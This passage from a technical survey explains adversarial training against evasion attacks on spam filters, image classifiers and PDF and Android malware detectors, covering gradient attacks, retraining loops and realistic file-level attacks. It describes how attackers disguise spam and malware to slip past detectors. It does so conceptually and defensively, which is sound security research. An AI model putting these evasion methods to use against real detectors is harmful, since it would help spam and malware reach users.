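Here f_w is the classifier with weights w, ℓ is the loss, δᵢ is a change to training example i, and Δ is the attack model, expressed as the set of changes the adversary can make.

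The inner maximization is the attack. With the classifier held fixed, it searches separately for the allowed change to each example that gives the highest loss. The correct label yᵢ stays the same, so the objective makes sense only if no change in Δ alters what the item is. Teo and colleagues give the example of two edits that turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

The outer half is training, which looks for the weights that minimize the sum of these worst-case losses. The worst change depends on the weights, so a developer has to search for it again after adjusting them. This is why a fixed collection of old attacks isn't enough, and why the spammer's unchanged word list was a serious gap in the 2005 experiment.

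To improve the weights, the developer needs to know how a small adjustment to them changes the worst-case loss. Teo and colleagues showed that, for their classifiers, the developer can find the worst change to an example, hold it fixed, and treat the altered example like any other training example. Adversarial training therefore only requires adding an attack to ordinary training software.

The objective gives a guarantee only if the inner search finds the maximum. Suppose the worst-case loss on an example is 5, but a weak attack finds a change with a loss of only 1. Training will then try to reduce the loss on that change and may not reduce the worst-case loss.

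The formula also lets the adversary alter every example. In most security settings, the inner maximum should apply only to malicious examples, as in the 2004 game. Applying it to benign ones trains the classifier against attacks that won't happen and may reduce its performance on unaltered data.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. Let the score be w·x + b, and let y be +1 for a malicious item and −1 for a benign one. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive if the label is right, and the loss falls as m grows. Suppose that the adversary can change each of the n features by at most ε in either direction. A change δ then alters the margin by

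y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ)

Each term involves only one feature, so the adversary can make each as low as possible on its own. The lowest value of y·wⱼ·δⱼ is −ε|wⱼ|, which the adversary gets by moving feature j the full distance ε against the correct label. Adding up the terms gives

worst-case margin = m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The sum in brackets is usually written ‖w‖₁. With the hinge loss, the worst-case loss is therefore

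max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖₁)

A developer can minimize this directly, without generating any adversarial examples. Doing so penalizes large weights, except on examples whose worst-case margin is already 1 or more.

The penalty is different if the adversary can change the features by a total of c. The most damaging attack then applies the whole change to the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the worst-case margin is m − c·max|wⱼ|. Suppose an item has three features, all equal to 1, and two classifiers have weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and no constant. Both have a margin of 3. If each feature can move by 0.5, both margins fall to 1.5. If the features can move by a total of 2, the first margin falls to −3 and the second to 1, so only the classifier with evenly spread weights still classifies the item correctly. An adversary with a limit on total change resembles a spammer who wants to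 change few words.

Biggio and Roli credit Xu and colleagues with showing in 2009 that, for linear SVMs, each limit on the adversary's changes corresponds to a particular penalty on the weights. Developers of spam filters had already tried to even out the weights by intuition. From this result, they could tell which kind of evenness protects against which attack.

The formula also explains how tiny changes can fool a classifier with many features. Each handwritten digit image in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, changing every pixel by only 0.1 can move the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05, or about 3.9.

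### Following the gradient

A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each feature, so adding a word may raise one message's score and lower another's. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that earlier evasion methods covered linear classifiers and some others with simply shaped boundaries, but not neural networks or most nonlinear SVMs.

For a while, nonlinear classifiers looked like a defence. Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear SVM. The same attack had succeeded half the time against a linear classifier, as Battista Biggio (2025) recounts in the talk *Wild Patterns: Twenty Years of Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning Security*. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the nonlinear transformation was hard for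 an attacker to invert.

The attack had been built for linear classifiers. Later in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes with each feature of a given item. Their attack takes a malicious item, changes it a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. After each step, it brings the item back within the permitted changes, which for PDF files meant adding keywords but not removing them.

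The attack succeeded against nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. It also worked without access to the detector, by using a surrogate trained on similar data. In the PDF experiments, the detector was trained on 500 files and the surrogate on only 100. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that their nonlinear detectors were vulnerable after all.

Biggio and colleagues proposed their gradient-based attack for testing classifiers and choosing between them, but it also gave adversarial training a general way to generate attacks, which it had lacked. Neural networks already learn by following gradients with respect to their weights, and the same software can compute gradients with respect to the input. Developers could now attack almost any differentiable classifier during training.

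### Neural networks and the name

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at gradient-based attacks while trying to understand what image classifiers had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, they found changes that people could barely see, such as one that made the network label a school bus an "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

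The researchers also trained networks on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small network trained this way on MNIST had an error rate below 1.2% on unaltered digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network with an ordinary penalty on its weights. The aim was to make the classifier more accurate, and there was no adversary trying to evade it.

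Finding the smallest change that flips a label is a poor way to model a real attacker. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who can make ten changes has no reason to stop at three just because the item has crossed the decision boundary. Using all ten makes the evasion more likely to succeed, particularly if the attacker is working from a surrogate model. The min-max objective fits this kind of attacker because its inner step maximizes the loss within a set limit on changes.

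Finding the smallest change was also slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step that follows from the linear derivation above. Over a small range, the loss of a neural network is roughly linear in the input, and the gradient ∇ℓ plays the part of the weights. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the change that raises the loss most is

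δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ)

and it raises the loss by about ε‖∇ℓ‖₁. The researchers called this the fast gradient sign method. It costs about as much as one ordinary training step, so they could make new adversarial examples for each version of the network as it learned. They gave equal weight to the loss on clean and altered images. In their main test on MNIST, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

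They called the procedure adversarial training, and the name took hold. The 17.9% figure covers only attacks that use the same single step. A network's loss is not really linear, so a single step can miss the change to the input that raises the loss most. A network may therefore learn to resist that step while remaining open to a more careful attack.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based training on the min-max objective and used a stronger attack to approximate its inner maximum. The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range and takes many small gradient steps, returning to the range whenever a step leaves it. Networks trained this way correctly labelled about 89% of attacked MNIST digits and about 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 attacks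 changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Biggio and Roli describe this as the first successful use of adversarial training to resist many different attack algorithms. It clearly improved on training against single-step attacks, but the networks still mislabelled more than half of the attacked photographs. All of those attacks also stayed within the range used in training, a limit that the researchers chose and that real adversaries would not have to observe.

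### Competing accounts of the origin

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning from the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. Many papers on neural networks treat the work by Szegedy and colleagues as its beginning, which Biggio and Roli call the field's primary misconception. They also cite a taxonomy of attacks from 2006, a workshop in 2007 and their own gradient attack of 2013. The dates support them on evasion attacks, but when adversarial training began depends on which part of the method one means.

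The idea of classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who responds to it goes back to Dalvi, Domingos and their colleagues in 2004. Their main method anticipated attacks without training on them. Retraining on correctly labelled attacks appears clearly in the good-word experiment of a different paper, published in 2005.

Worst-case training is older than either and did not come from security. Globerson and Roweis relate their method to a 2003 report by El Ghaoui and colleagues, which assumed that the developer knew only the region in which each training example lay and looked for the classifier that performed best in the worst case. Image recognition had its own tradition of training on altered examples. Teo and colleagues cite 2002 work that trained SVMs on shifted and distorted copies of images, although those copies were not chosen to fool the classifier.

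Security researchers have a good claim to have trained on attacks first, but there is much less reason to think that the neural network version descends from their work. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as parallel discoveries from different starting points, and they say that neural network researchers independently rediscovered much of what the security field already knew.

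The phrase "adversarial training" is harder to trace than the method. Lowd and Meek wrote of frequent retraining, Globerson and Roweis of robust learning, and Teo and colleagues of invariances. Biggio and Roli's timeline lists "adversarial training" under Szegedy and colleagues, but the two applied that label retrospectively in 2018. The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues made the name standard, though others may have used it earlier.

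The term "adversarial training" has other meanings too. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014, train a network that produces images against one that distinguishes them from real images, and people also call this adversarial training. In security, Biggio and Roli use "adversarial training examples" to mean poisoned data, which a developer would want to keep out of the training set.

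## The retraining loop, step by step

Goodfellow, Madry and their colleagues generated attacks while a neural network was still learning. A retraining loop instead alternates between training a classifier to completion and attacking it, without changing the training software. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) described a general version for security classifiers, called RAD ("retraining with adversarial examples"), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*.

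A developer who uses RAD supplies a learning algorithm, which can be of any kind, and an attack procedure. The attack procedure takes the current classifier and a malicious example, and returns the version of that example that the adversary would send. If no change is worth making, it returns the example unaltered. The loop runs like this:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Run the attack procedure on every malicious example, against the current classifier.
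3. Add each result that is new for its example to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when a full pass over the malicious examples gives no new attack.

Every attack starts from the original example, and benign examples stay unchanged. Nobody has to label the modified examples, because a disguised spam message is still spam. Periodic retraining on newly arrived mail does require people to label it, and by the time they have done so the spammers have usually changed tactics. Li and Vorobeychik had called periodic retraining a weak solution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*.

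### The loop on a four-word filter

The naive Bayes filter from the 2004 example looks for "mortgage", "linguistics", "talk" and "lab", and blocks a message if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. Suppose it learns from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, with the same word frequencies as before. The spammer can add up to two words to a message, but adds as few as possible and prefers the most effective words.

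The first filter blocks 422 of the 500 spam messages that mention "mortgage". The spammer's easiest disguise for all 422 is to add "linguistics". RAD adds the disguised messages to the spam and retrains the filter.

The second filter blocks messages that contain "mortgage" with "linguistics", but it still delivers those that contain "mortgage" with "talk" and "lab". The spammer can now get 469 blocked messages through by making sure they contain both "talk" and "lab". RAD adds these messages too, which brings the spam in the training data to 1,891 messages. The third filter blocks messages that contain "mortgage" even with all three innocent words. No disguise works any more, so the next pass finds nothing new and the loop stops.

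| Odds that the message is spam | First filter | Second filter | Third filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 40.5 | 54.6 | 51.5 |
| mortgage, linguistics | 4.5 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| mortgage, talk, lab | 4.5 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
| all four words | 0.5 | 3.0 | 12.1 |
| **Legitimate mail blocked** | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

Under attack, the first filter catches no spam and the third catches 500 messages. The other 500 never mention "mortgage". All three filters deliver them, so the spammer has no reason to change them, and they give the retraining loop no new examples. False positives rise from 1.9% to 5.0%, because mentioning linguistics no longer counts in favor of a legitimate message about a mortgage.

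A developer who stopped after one retraining would be left with the second filter, which a spammer can evade with two words. Retraining once has also given mixed results on malware. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse and colleagues (2016) trained several neural networks further on 20, 100 or 250 malware samples modified to evade detection. Training on a modest number of these samples made some networks harder to fool, but training on more raised the share of successful attacks again, to as much as 79%. Networks trained on equal amounts of malware and benign software improved only with all 250 samples.

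### Why earlier attacks stay in the training data

A filter that learns only from the latest mail can fall into a cycle, as it did in the repeated game of 2004. Suppose the four-word filter learned only from each round's disguised spam. The odds that a message containing "mortgage" and "linguistics" is spam would rise from 4.5 to 23.5 after the first retraining, then fall to 1.1 after the second, and the spammer would return to that disguise.

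Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of retraining in general, for any model whose use changes the data it will meet. If D(θₜ) is the distribution of items that arrive in response to model θₜ, the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over items z from D(θₜ)

Under some conditions this process settles on a stable model, one that is optimal for the data that results from deploying it. But *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) points out that a stable model is generally not the one with the lowest loss once people have responded. The process also doesn't always settle. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that, in a simple setting where only some people respond strategically, the retrained classifier swings between two thresholds.

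Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers and an adversary who can move every feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if its average for each label is within ε of zero. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for malicious items and −0.3 for benign ones, and ε is 0.5. A classifier trained on unaltered data gives the feature a positive weight, so the adversary lowers the feature's average to −0.2 in malicious items and raises it to +0.2 in benign ones. A classifier trained only on these altered items gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then moves the feature the other way, and the next round of training makes the weight positive again. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

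If the training data had also included the original items, the malicious average would have been +0.05, and the classifier would have given the feature little weight, which is roughly right. Balcan and colleagues show that their game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

### What the final training loss guarantees

Li and colleagues judge a filter by its adversarial risk, the total loss on the training data after the adversary has responded to the filter:

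R(w) = Σ ℓ(−1, f_w(xᵢ)) over benign examples + Σ ℓ(+1, f_w(O(w, xᵢ))) over malicious examples + a penalty on large weights

Here O(w, xᵢ) is the attack procedure's output for xᵢ against a filter with weights w. Unlike the min-max objective, R allows for an adversary with aims other than maximizing the filter's loss, and it leaves benign mail unmodified. Minimizing R directly is hard because any adjustment to the weights can change every output of the attack procedure.

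RAD minimizes an ordinary training loss instead. If Nᵢ is the set of attacks collected for malicious example i, the loss in the last round is

T(w) = Σ ℓ(−1, f_w(xᵢ)) over benign examples + Σ [ℓ(+1, f_w(xᵢ)) + Σ ℓ(+1, f_w(x′)) over x′ in Nᵢ] over malicious examples + the same penalty

Li and colleagues prove that T is never lower than the best achievable adversarial risk. Let w* be the weights from the last round. Since the loop has stopped, the adversary's reply to w* is already in the training data for every malicious example, either as the original or as one of the attacks in Nᵢ. T(w*) therefore includes the loss on that reply, together with the losses on all the other versions of the same example. No loss is negative, so leaving out the other versions can only lower the total, and what remains is exactly R(w*). This gives

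T(w*) ≥ R(w*) ≥ min R(w)

Li and colleagues state the result as a bound on the last term, the minimum. That bound means only that some good filter exists. The bound on the middle term is more useful to a developer, because it means that the filter the developer has just trained is at least as good under attack as its training loss suggests.

The bound is tightest for the third filter in the example. With each error counted as 1 and the penalty ignored, the filter makes 550 errors on its training data: it misses 500 spam messages and blocks 50 legitimate ones. It also makes 550 errors under attack, because it catches every disguise that RAD collected.

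The bound is loose when the filter does poorly on several versions of the same example. If one spam message and its three disguises have losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, they add 1.0 to the training loss. The spammer can send only one of them, so the message adds at most 0.4 to the adversarial risk. After 20 rounds an example may have 21 versions, and a high training loss is then a poor measure of how the filter would perform in use. Counting every version also pulls the filter towards blocking, since each malicious example can count many times while each benign one counts once.

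Giving the versions of a message a combined weight of one would correct this, but the bound would no longer hold, because their average loss in this example is 0.25, which is less than the 0.4 the spammer can cause. Li and colleagues warn that reweighting the attacks to restore the original balance loses the guarantee. Removing old attacks also loses it, because the adversary might reply with one that the developer has removed.

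The proof also requires the loop to stop. If the number of possible messages is finite, the loop must stop eventually, because each round adds something new until nothing is left to add. That could still take far too many rounds, since 2,000 words that can each be present or absent make 2^2,000 possible messages, but in the experiments RAD stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. With continuous features, a developer may have to stop the loop once the weights hardly change, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

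The most demanding condition, which the min-max objective shares, is that the attack procedure must find the same attack the real attacker would. The proof can fail even when two disguises are equally good, if the procedure always picks one and the spammer picks the other. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports an example from malware detection, in which repeated retraining on attacks computed from feature values left one detector 8% less resistant to attacks on real apps than the original.

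### Searching one feature at a time

Finding the best attack is often intractable, so Li and colleagues use a simple search that works with any classifier. The adversary wants a low score and few changes, and the search tries to minimize the sum

Q(x) = f(x) + c(x, xᵢ)

where f(x) is the classifier's score, positive for malicious, and c is the cost of turning the original xᵢ into x. The search picks a feature at random, changes it to whichever value lowers Q most, and then picks another. It stops when the improvements become negligible. If the classifier still labels the result malicious, the search returns the original, on the assumption that a disguise that fails is worth nothing.

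For a linear filter with a suitable cost function and continuous features, this search finds the best attack. With other classifiers, it can get stuck before finding that attack. For example, a filter might give a spam message a score of 3.0 and treat "talk" and "lab" together as a sign of academic mail, but ignore either word alone. The cost function assigns 0.2 to each added word. Adding one raises Q from 3.0 to 3.2, so the search rejects it. Adding both would lower the score to −1.0 and Q to −0.6, but the search never tries this because it changes one word at a time.

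The remedy is to repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. A search that happens to start with "lab" included will then add "talk". Li and colleagues found that the probability of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added restarts, and they extended the bound to allow for the remaining misses. For 1,000 malicious examples and a search that fails 1% of the time, their formula adds an allowance of about 19 errors, at 95% confidence. The allowance covers only failures of the search, not errors that arise because the cost function c poorly describes what spammers care about.

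### Tests on the Enron emails

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with SMA, a method that Li and Vorobeychik had published in 2014. SMA is designed to minimize the adversarial risk directly. It combines the filter's training and every spammer's best reply in one optimization problem, with yes-or-no variables that select an attack for each malicious example. In principle the problem needs constraints for every possible message, and even 30 binary features allow more than a billion messages. SMA therefore starts with a few attacks, solves the problem, adds the best attacks on the resulting filter, and solves it again. It also groups the malicious examples into 100 clusters and treats each cluster as a single spammer.

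On Enron emails reduced to 30 binary features, RAD scored nearly as well as SMA and ran far faster, while an ordinary SVM was much easier to evade. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam. SMA's clustering is an approximation, and the 2014 paper claims only a locally optimal solution, although SMA is often described as exact and Li and colleagues present the comparison as one with the optimum. The result therefore shows that a simple loop can nearly match a much more elaborate method, but not that it reaches the best possible filter.

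SMA cannot handle many more than 30 features, so the larger tests compare only RAD with ordinary training. They used 2,000 word frequencies from the Enron emails to train logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers. The researchers varied the spammer's penalty for each change. When the penalty was low, the ordinary classifiers did badly, especially the two linear ones. The retrained classifiers kept high accuracy, precision and recall almost regardless of the penalty. Among the ordinary classifiers, the neural network was the hardest to evade when the features were frequencies but the easiest when they were binary. RAD still protected it with binary features.

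On unaltered MNIST test data, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better. The four-word example would suggest worse results, because there the loop could only make the filter rely entirely on "mortgage". A classifier with hundreds or thousands of features can use other evidence.

In most of these tests, the simulated spammer used the same kind of search as the training did, so good results were unsurprising. In one of the exceptions, the defender assumed an exponential cost function while the attacker's was quadratic, and RAD still worked well. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) reports similar results for several wrong assumptions about the adversary.

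The test closest to reality used human evaders. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to get spam and phishing emails past a filter. For each task, participants received one of 10 emails and had 20 attempts, with immediate feedback. They earned between $1 and $5, with higher pay the closer a successful version stayed to the original. Participants found this hard, and even a filter that classified consistently blocked 77% of their submissions. Synonyms made up less than 3% of their edits, as they preferred to change letters within words.

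Ke and colleagues trained a model to imitate how the participants edited emails, and Li and colleagues used that model as RAD's attack procedure. The retrained filter caught clearly more of the participants' actual submissions than an ordinary SVM did. The participants were also much weaker attackers than the automated search, which suggests that training against the search prepares a filter for stronger attacks than it will usually face. However, the test had only 10 original emails, and the participants were not professional spammers. They had also edited the emails to evade a naive Bayes filter, although Li and colleagues describe it as an SVM, so their edits weren't aimed at the classifiers in this test.

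### Fresh attacks for every tree

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had tried a related loop a year earlier on boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than some value, and outputs a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Its score moves in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient. But on the task of telling a handwritten 2 from a 6, boosted trees and random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, were the easiest to fool of the seven models tested.

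The researchers' remedy, adversarial boosting, generates attacks before building each tree. For each of the 11,876 training images, a fast search changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel that most worsens the current model's prediction. It can change at most 28 of the 784 pixels, which is too few to turn a 2 into a 6. The next tree learns from the original images and these new attacks, all correctly labelled. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million attacks, but no round used more than 24,000 images.

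This loop discards its old attacks, whereas RAD requires keeping them. Discarding them may still work because the old trees remain in the model, so what they learned from earlier attacks still contributes to the score. RAD's proof doesn't apply to this loop, and Kantchelian and colleagues don't offer another proof.

The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for ordinary boosted trees. That is a difference of one image out of 1,990, and the researchers had tuned all the models on those same images. Hardening did no visible harm to performance on clean images, although it did need deeper trees.

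To measure robustness, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would fool each model on 100 images. The hardened trees were the most robust by number of pixels changed. Part of this advantage may come from the search, which hadn't finished for the hardened model after a day. They report the best attack found within an hour, so smaller successful changes may exist.

They also used three measures of change that account for how far each pixel moves. By all three, the hardened trees were easier to fool than the ordinary ones. Training against an adversary who changes a few pixels a lot had left the model more exposed to one who changes many pixels slightly. This hardly mattered in the experiment, since handwritten digits have no real adversary, but the developer of a malware detector would have to know which kind of change to expect.

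### Attacks inside each training step

The training methods of Goodfellow and Madry use each attack for one small adjustment of the weights and then discard it, whereas RAD keeps every attack. With 1,000 malicious examples and 20 rounds, RAD runs about 20,000 attacks and trains 20 classifiers on a growing dataset. Training a neural network with 100 passes over the same examples, using new attacks each time, takes 100,000 attacks but only one training run and no extra storage. RAD is therefore attractive when attacks are slow and training is fast, as with a linear spam filter. For a large network, the Goodfellow and Madry methods are more attractive, particularly with an attack that needs little computation, such as the fast gradient sign method.

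Li and Vorobeychik note that mixing attacks into the training steps loses RAD's guarantee, especially if the attacks replace the original examples. Training may also cycle, as Balcan and colleagues describe, because each step responds only to the latest attacks. Their proof assumes that each side responds fully before the other moves, whereas ordinary training takes small steps that only partly undo earlier learning. Even so, standard adversarial training failed to converge in their experiments.

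Li and colleagues suggest that RAD can also add new attacks one at a time and adjust the existing weights for each, which avoids training from scratch in every round. They also cut the running time by grouping similar malicious examples and attacking only the centre of each group, and the retrained filters stayed about as accurate.

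## Which attacks to train on: altered feature values or working files

Retraining protects a detector only if the developer's attack procedure resembles what real attackers do. Most such procedures are feature-space attacks, which alter a list of feature values. A malware author has to make a problem-space attack, which alters the real file and must leave it working. A developer can compute a feature-space attack in milliseconds with standard software, but a problem-space attack can take minutes per file because the developer may have to run each altered program to check that it still works. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether training on altered feature values protects a detector against altered files.

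### Why a list of feature values may match no file

Usually nobody can turn a list of feature values back into a file. Suppose a detector looks for traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, using three features: the number of connections, the average bytes per connection and the total bytes. Ten connections averaging 500 bytes total 5,000 bytes. A feature-space attack might lower the total to 4,000 without changing the other two values. The detector may then label the traffic benign, but no real traffic has those three values. An attack on a PDF detector might similarly raise the value for the number of objects in a file while lowering the value for its size.

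Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe what happens when an attacker tries to build a real file with the desired values. If z is the original file, T the changes made to it and φ the step that extracts the features, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original list of values and δ is the change the attacker wanted. The last term, η, stands for side-effect features, which change only because the file has to remain valid and realistic.

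Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious Android app a score of +2.0 and labels anything above 0 malicious. The attacker wants to add two features typical of benign apps, each with a weight of −1.2, which would lower the score to −0.4. But the code that contains these features depends on other code, which adds features with weights of +0.3 and +0.5. The modified app therefore scores +0.4, and the detector still catches it. Such side effects can also help the attacker. In software, the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance and has to search by trial and error.

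### Four conditions for a realistic attack

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, anyone who designs a problem-space attack should specify four things:

1. Which changes the attacker can make to a real file. Many attacks on malware detectors only add content, because removing code may break the program.
2. Which behaviour the altered file must keep. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers rely on tests.
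3. What makes the altered file plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. Which automatic cleaning the change must survive before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

They then built an attack on Android detectors that copies working code from benign apps into malicious ones. In tests on a collection of 170,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version with more evenly spread weights. Each evasive app took a few minutes to make.

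Early studies of neural networks for malware had met some of these conditions. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse and colleagues only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. This keeps the malware working, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could detect and discard permissions that the app never uses. Al-Dujaili and colleagues applied the min-max objective to malware in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018). Their features were all yes-or-no values, so the inner search flipped individual values instead of taking small gradient steps, and it was limited to feature lists that preserved the malware's function.

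A theoretical argument supports training in feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack, which alters a real file, can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that allow every change that can be made to such a file. A detector that withstood every feature-space attack within those constraints would therefore withstand every altered file.

Training falls short of this ideal for at least two reasons. First, developers usually limit how many features an attack may change, or by how much, but a real attack may exceed those limits because a malware author can add large amounts of inactive code without changing what the malware does. Second, training also teaches the detector to block combinations of values that no file can have, which may make it worse at classifying ordinary files. How much either problem matters has to be measured.

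### A direct test on PDF detectors

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of training on four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure (which objects it contains and how they connect), using 6,087 and 961 yes-or-no features respectively. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata. One version uses numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

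The realistic attack was EvadeML, which randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF and builds on the variants that seem most promising. It has access to the detector's scores but not its inner workings. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that the file is still malicious.

Tong and colleagues hardened each detector with the same retraining loop as RAD. One version of the loop used EvadeML on 40 malicious files, and another used the search that changes one feature value at a time. They then ran EvadeML against each hardened detector on 100 other malicious files. The table shows the share of these files that each detector still caught, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The last column is for a modified form of feature-space training.

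| Detector | Original | Trained on feature values | Trained on working files | Trained on feature values, with conserved features protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Against SL2013, 38% of the attacks still succeeded after feature-space training, but only 4% did after training on working files. Reaching 4% took ten rounds of retraining, and evasion became harder for EvadeML only after the sixth. A developer who stopped after two or three rounds might have concluded that training on working files didn't help much.

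The results were quite different for PDFRate, where training on altered feature values did slightly better than training on working files for the numerical version. The yes-or-no version resisted EvadeML without any hardening. Replacing numbers with yes-or-no values protected this detector as well as any training did.

### Protecting the features that malware needs

The last column of the table comes from repeating the feature-space training with one small change to the attack, which could no longer alter conserved features. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker cannot change on its own without destroying the file's malicious function. Examples in PDF malware include the objects that hold or launch a malicious script. The researchers found eight conserved features in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

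This raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. A likely reason is that an unrestricted attack can remove the malicious script from the feature list, so that the features describe a harmless file. The detector then trains on those features as if they were malware and learns to rely less on features that working malware needs.

Only three of the eight features that a linear classifier selected as most useful for SL2013 were conserved, so conserved features are not necessarily the best predictors of malware. A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack but performed poorly on unaltered files, missing 11% of malicious ones at a 4% false positive rate. The conserved features are therefore more useful as limits on the simulated attack than as a complete detector.

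Choosing which features to protect takes some care. Tong and colleagues also tried protecting only the features that involve JavaScript, the obvious choice for an expert. This worked perfectly for SL2013 but gave Hidost a robustness of only 53%, compared with 100% for the features found by their automated procedure.

### Training on one attack and facing another

The detectors in the column for working files were trained on EvadeML and tested against it too, which favored them. They did much worse against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to add benign-looking features to malware, evaded most of them every time. The detectors trained with conserved features caught every MalGAN example.

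But MalGAN only alters feature values. Tong and colleagues count it as realistic because objects are easy to add to a PDF, but they did not build the files. Two attacks that produced real files therefore provide more convincing evidence. One hides malicious code inside benign PDFs and defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. The other exploits a flaw in how PDFRate reads features. It cut the robustness of the numerical version trained on EvadeML to about 30%, while the version trained on feature values still caught every attack file.

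Berger and colleagues repeated the comparison on Android apps in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, with a linear detector and a neural network, both using DREBIN's features. Two of their realistic attacks disguise parts of an app's code, and two disguise its permission requests. The feature-space training used either the same one-feature-at-a-time search or random changes. The table again shows the share of attacked apps that each detector caught.

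| Detector and attack | Original | Trained on search | Trained on random changes | Trained on the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, suspicious code hidden | 65% | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| Linear, text in code encrypted | 80% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Linear, all permissions disguised | 42% | 53% | 55% | 88% |
| Linear, some permissions disguised | 47% | 59% | 53% | 84% |
| Neural network, suspicious code hidden | 77% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
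| Neural network, text in code encrypted | 84% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Neural network, all permissions disguised | 61% | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| Neural network, some permissions disguised | 59% | 51% | 63% | 81% |

Each figure comes from only 100 apps, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gaps for disguised permissions are far too large to be. The linear detector did 25 to 35 points worse after feature-space training than after training on the real attack, and training on the search made the neural network easier to evade than before. For disguised code, the neural network gained almost nothing from any kind of training.

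### Text, network traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* whether unrealistic attacks, which are quick to compute, could replace realistic ones in general. The realistic attacks took between 4 and 22,650 times as long to compute as the unrealistic ones. For Windows malware, a realistic example took 45 seconds and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

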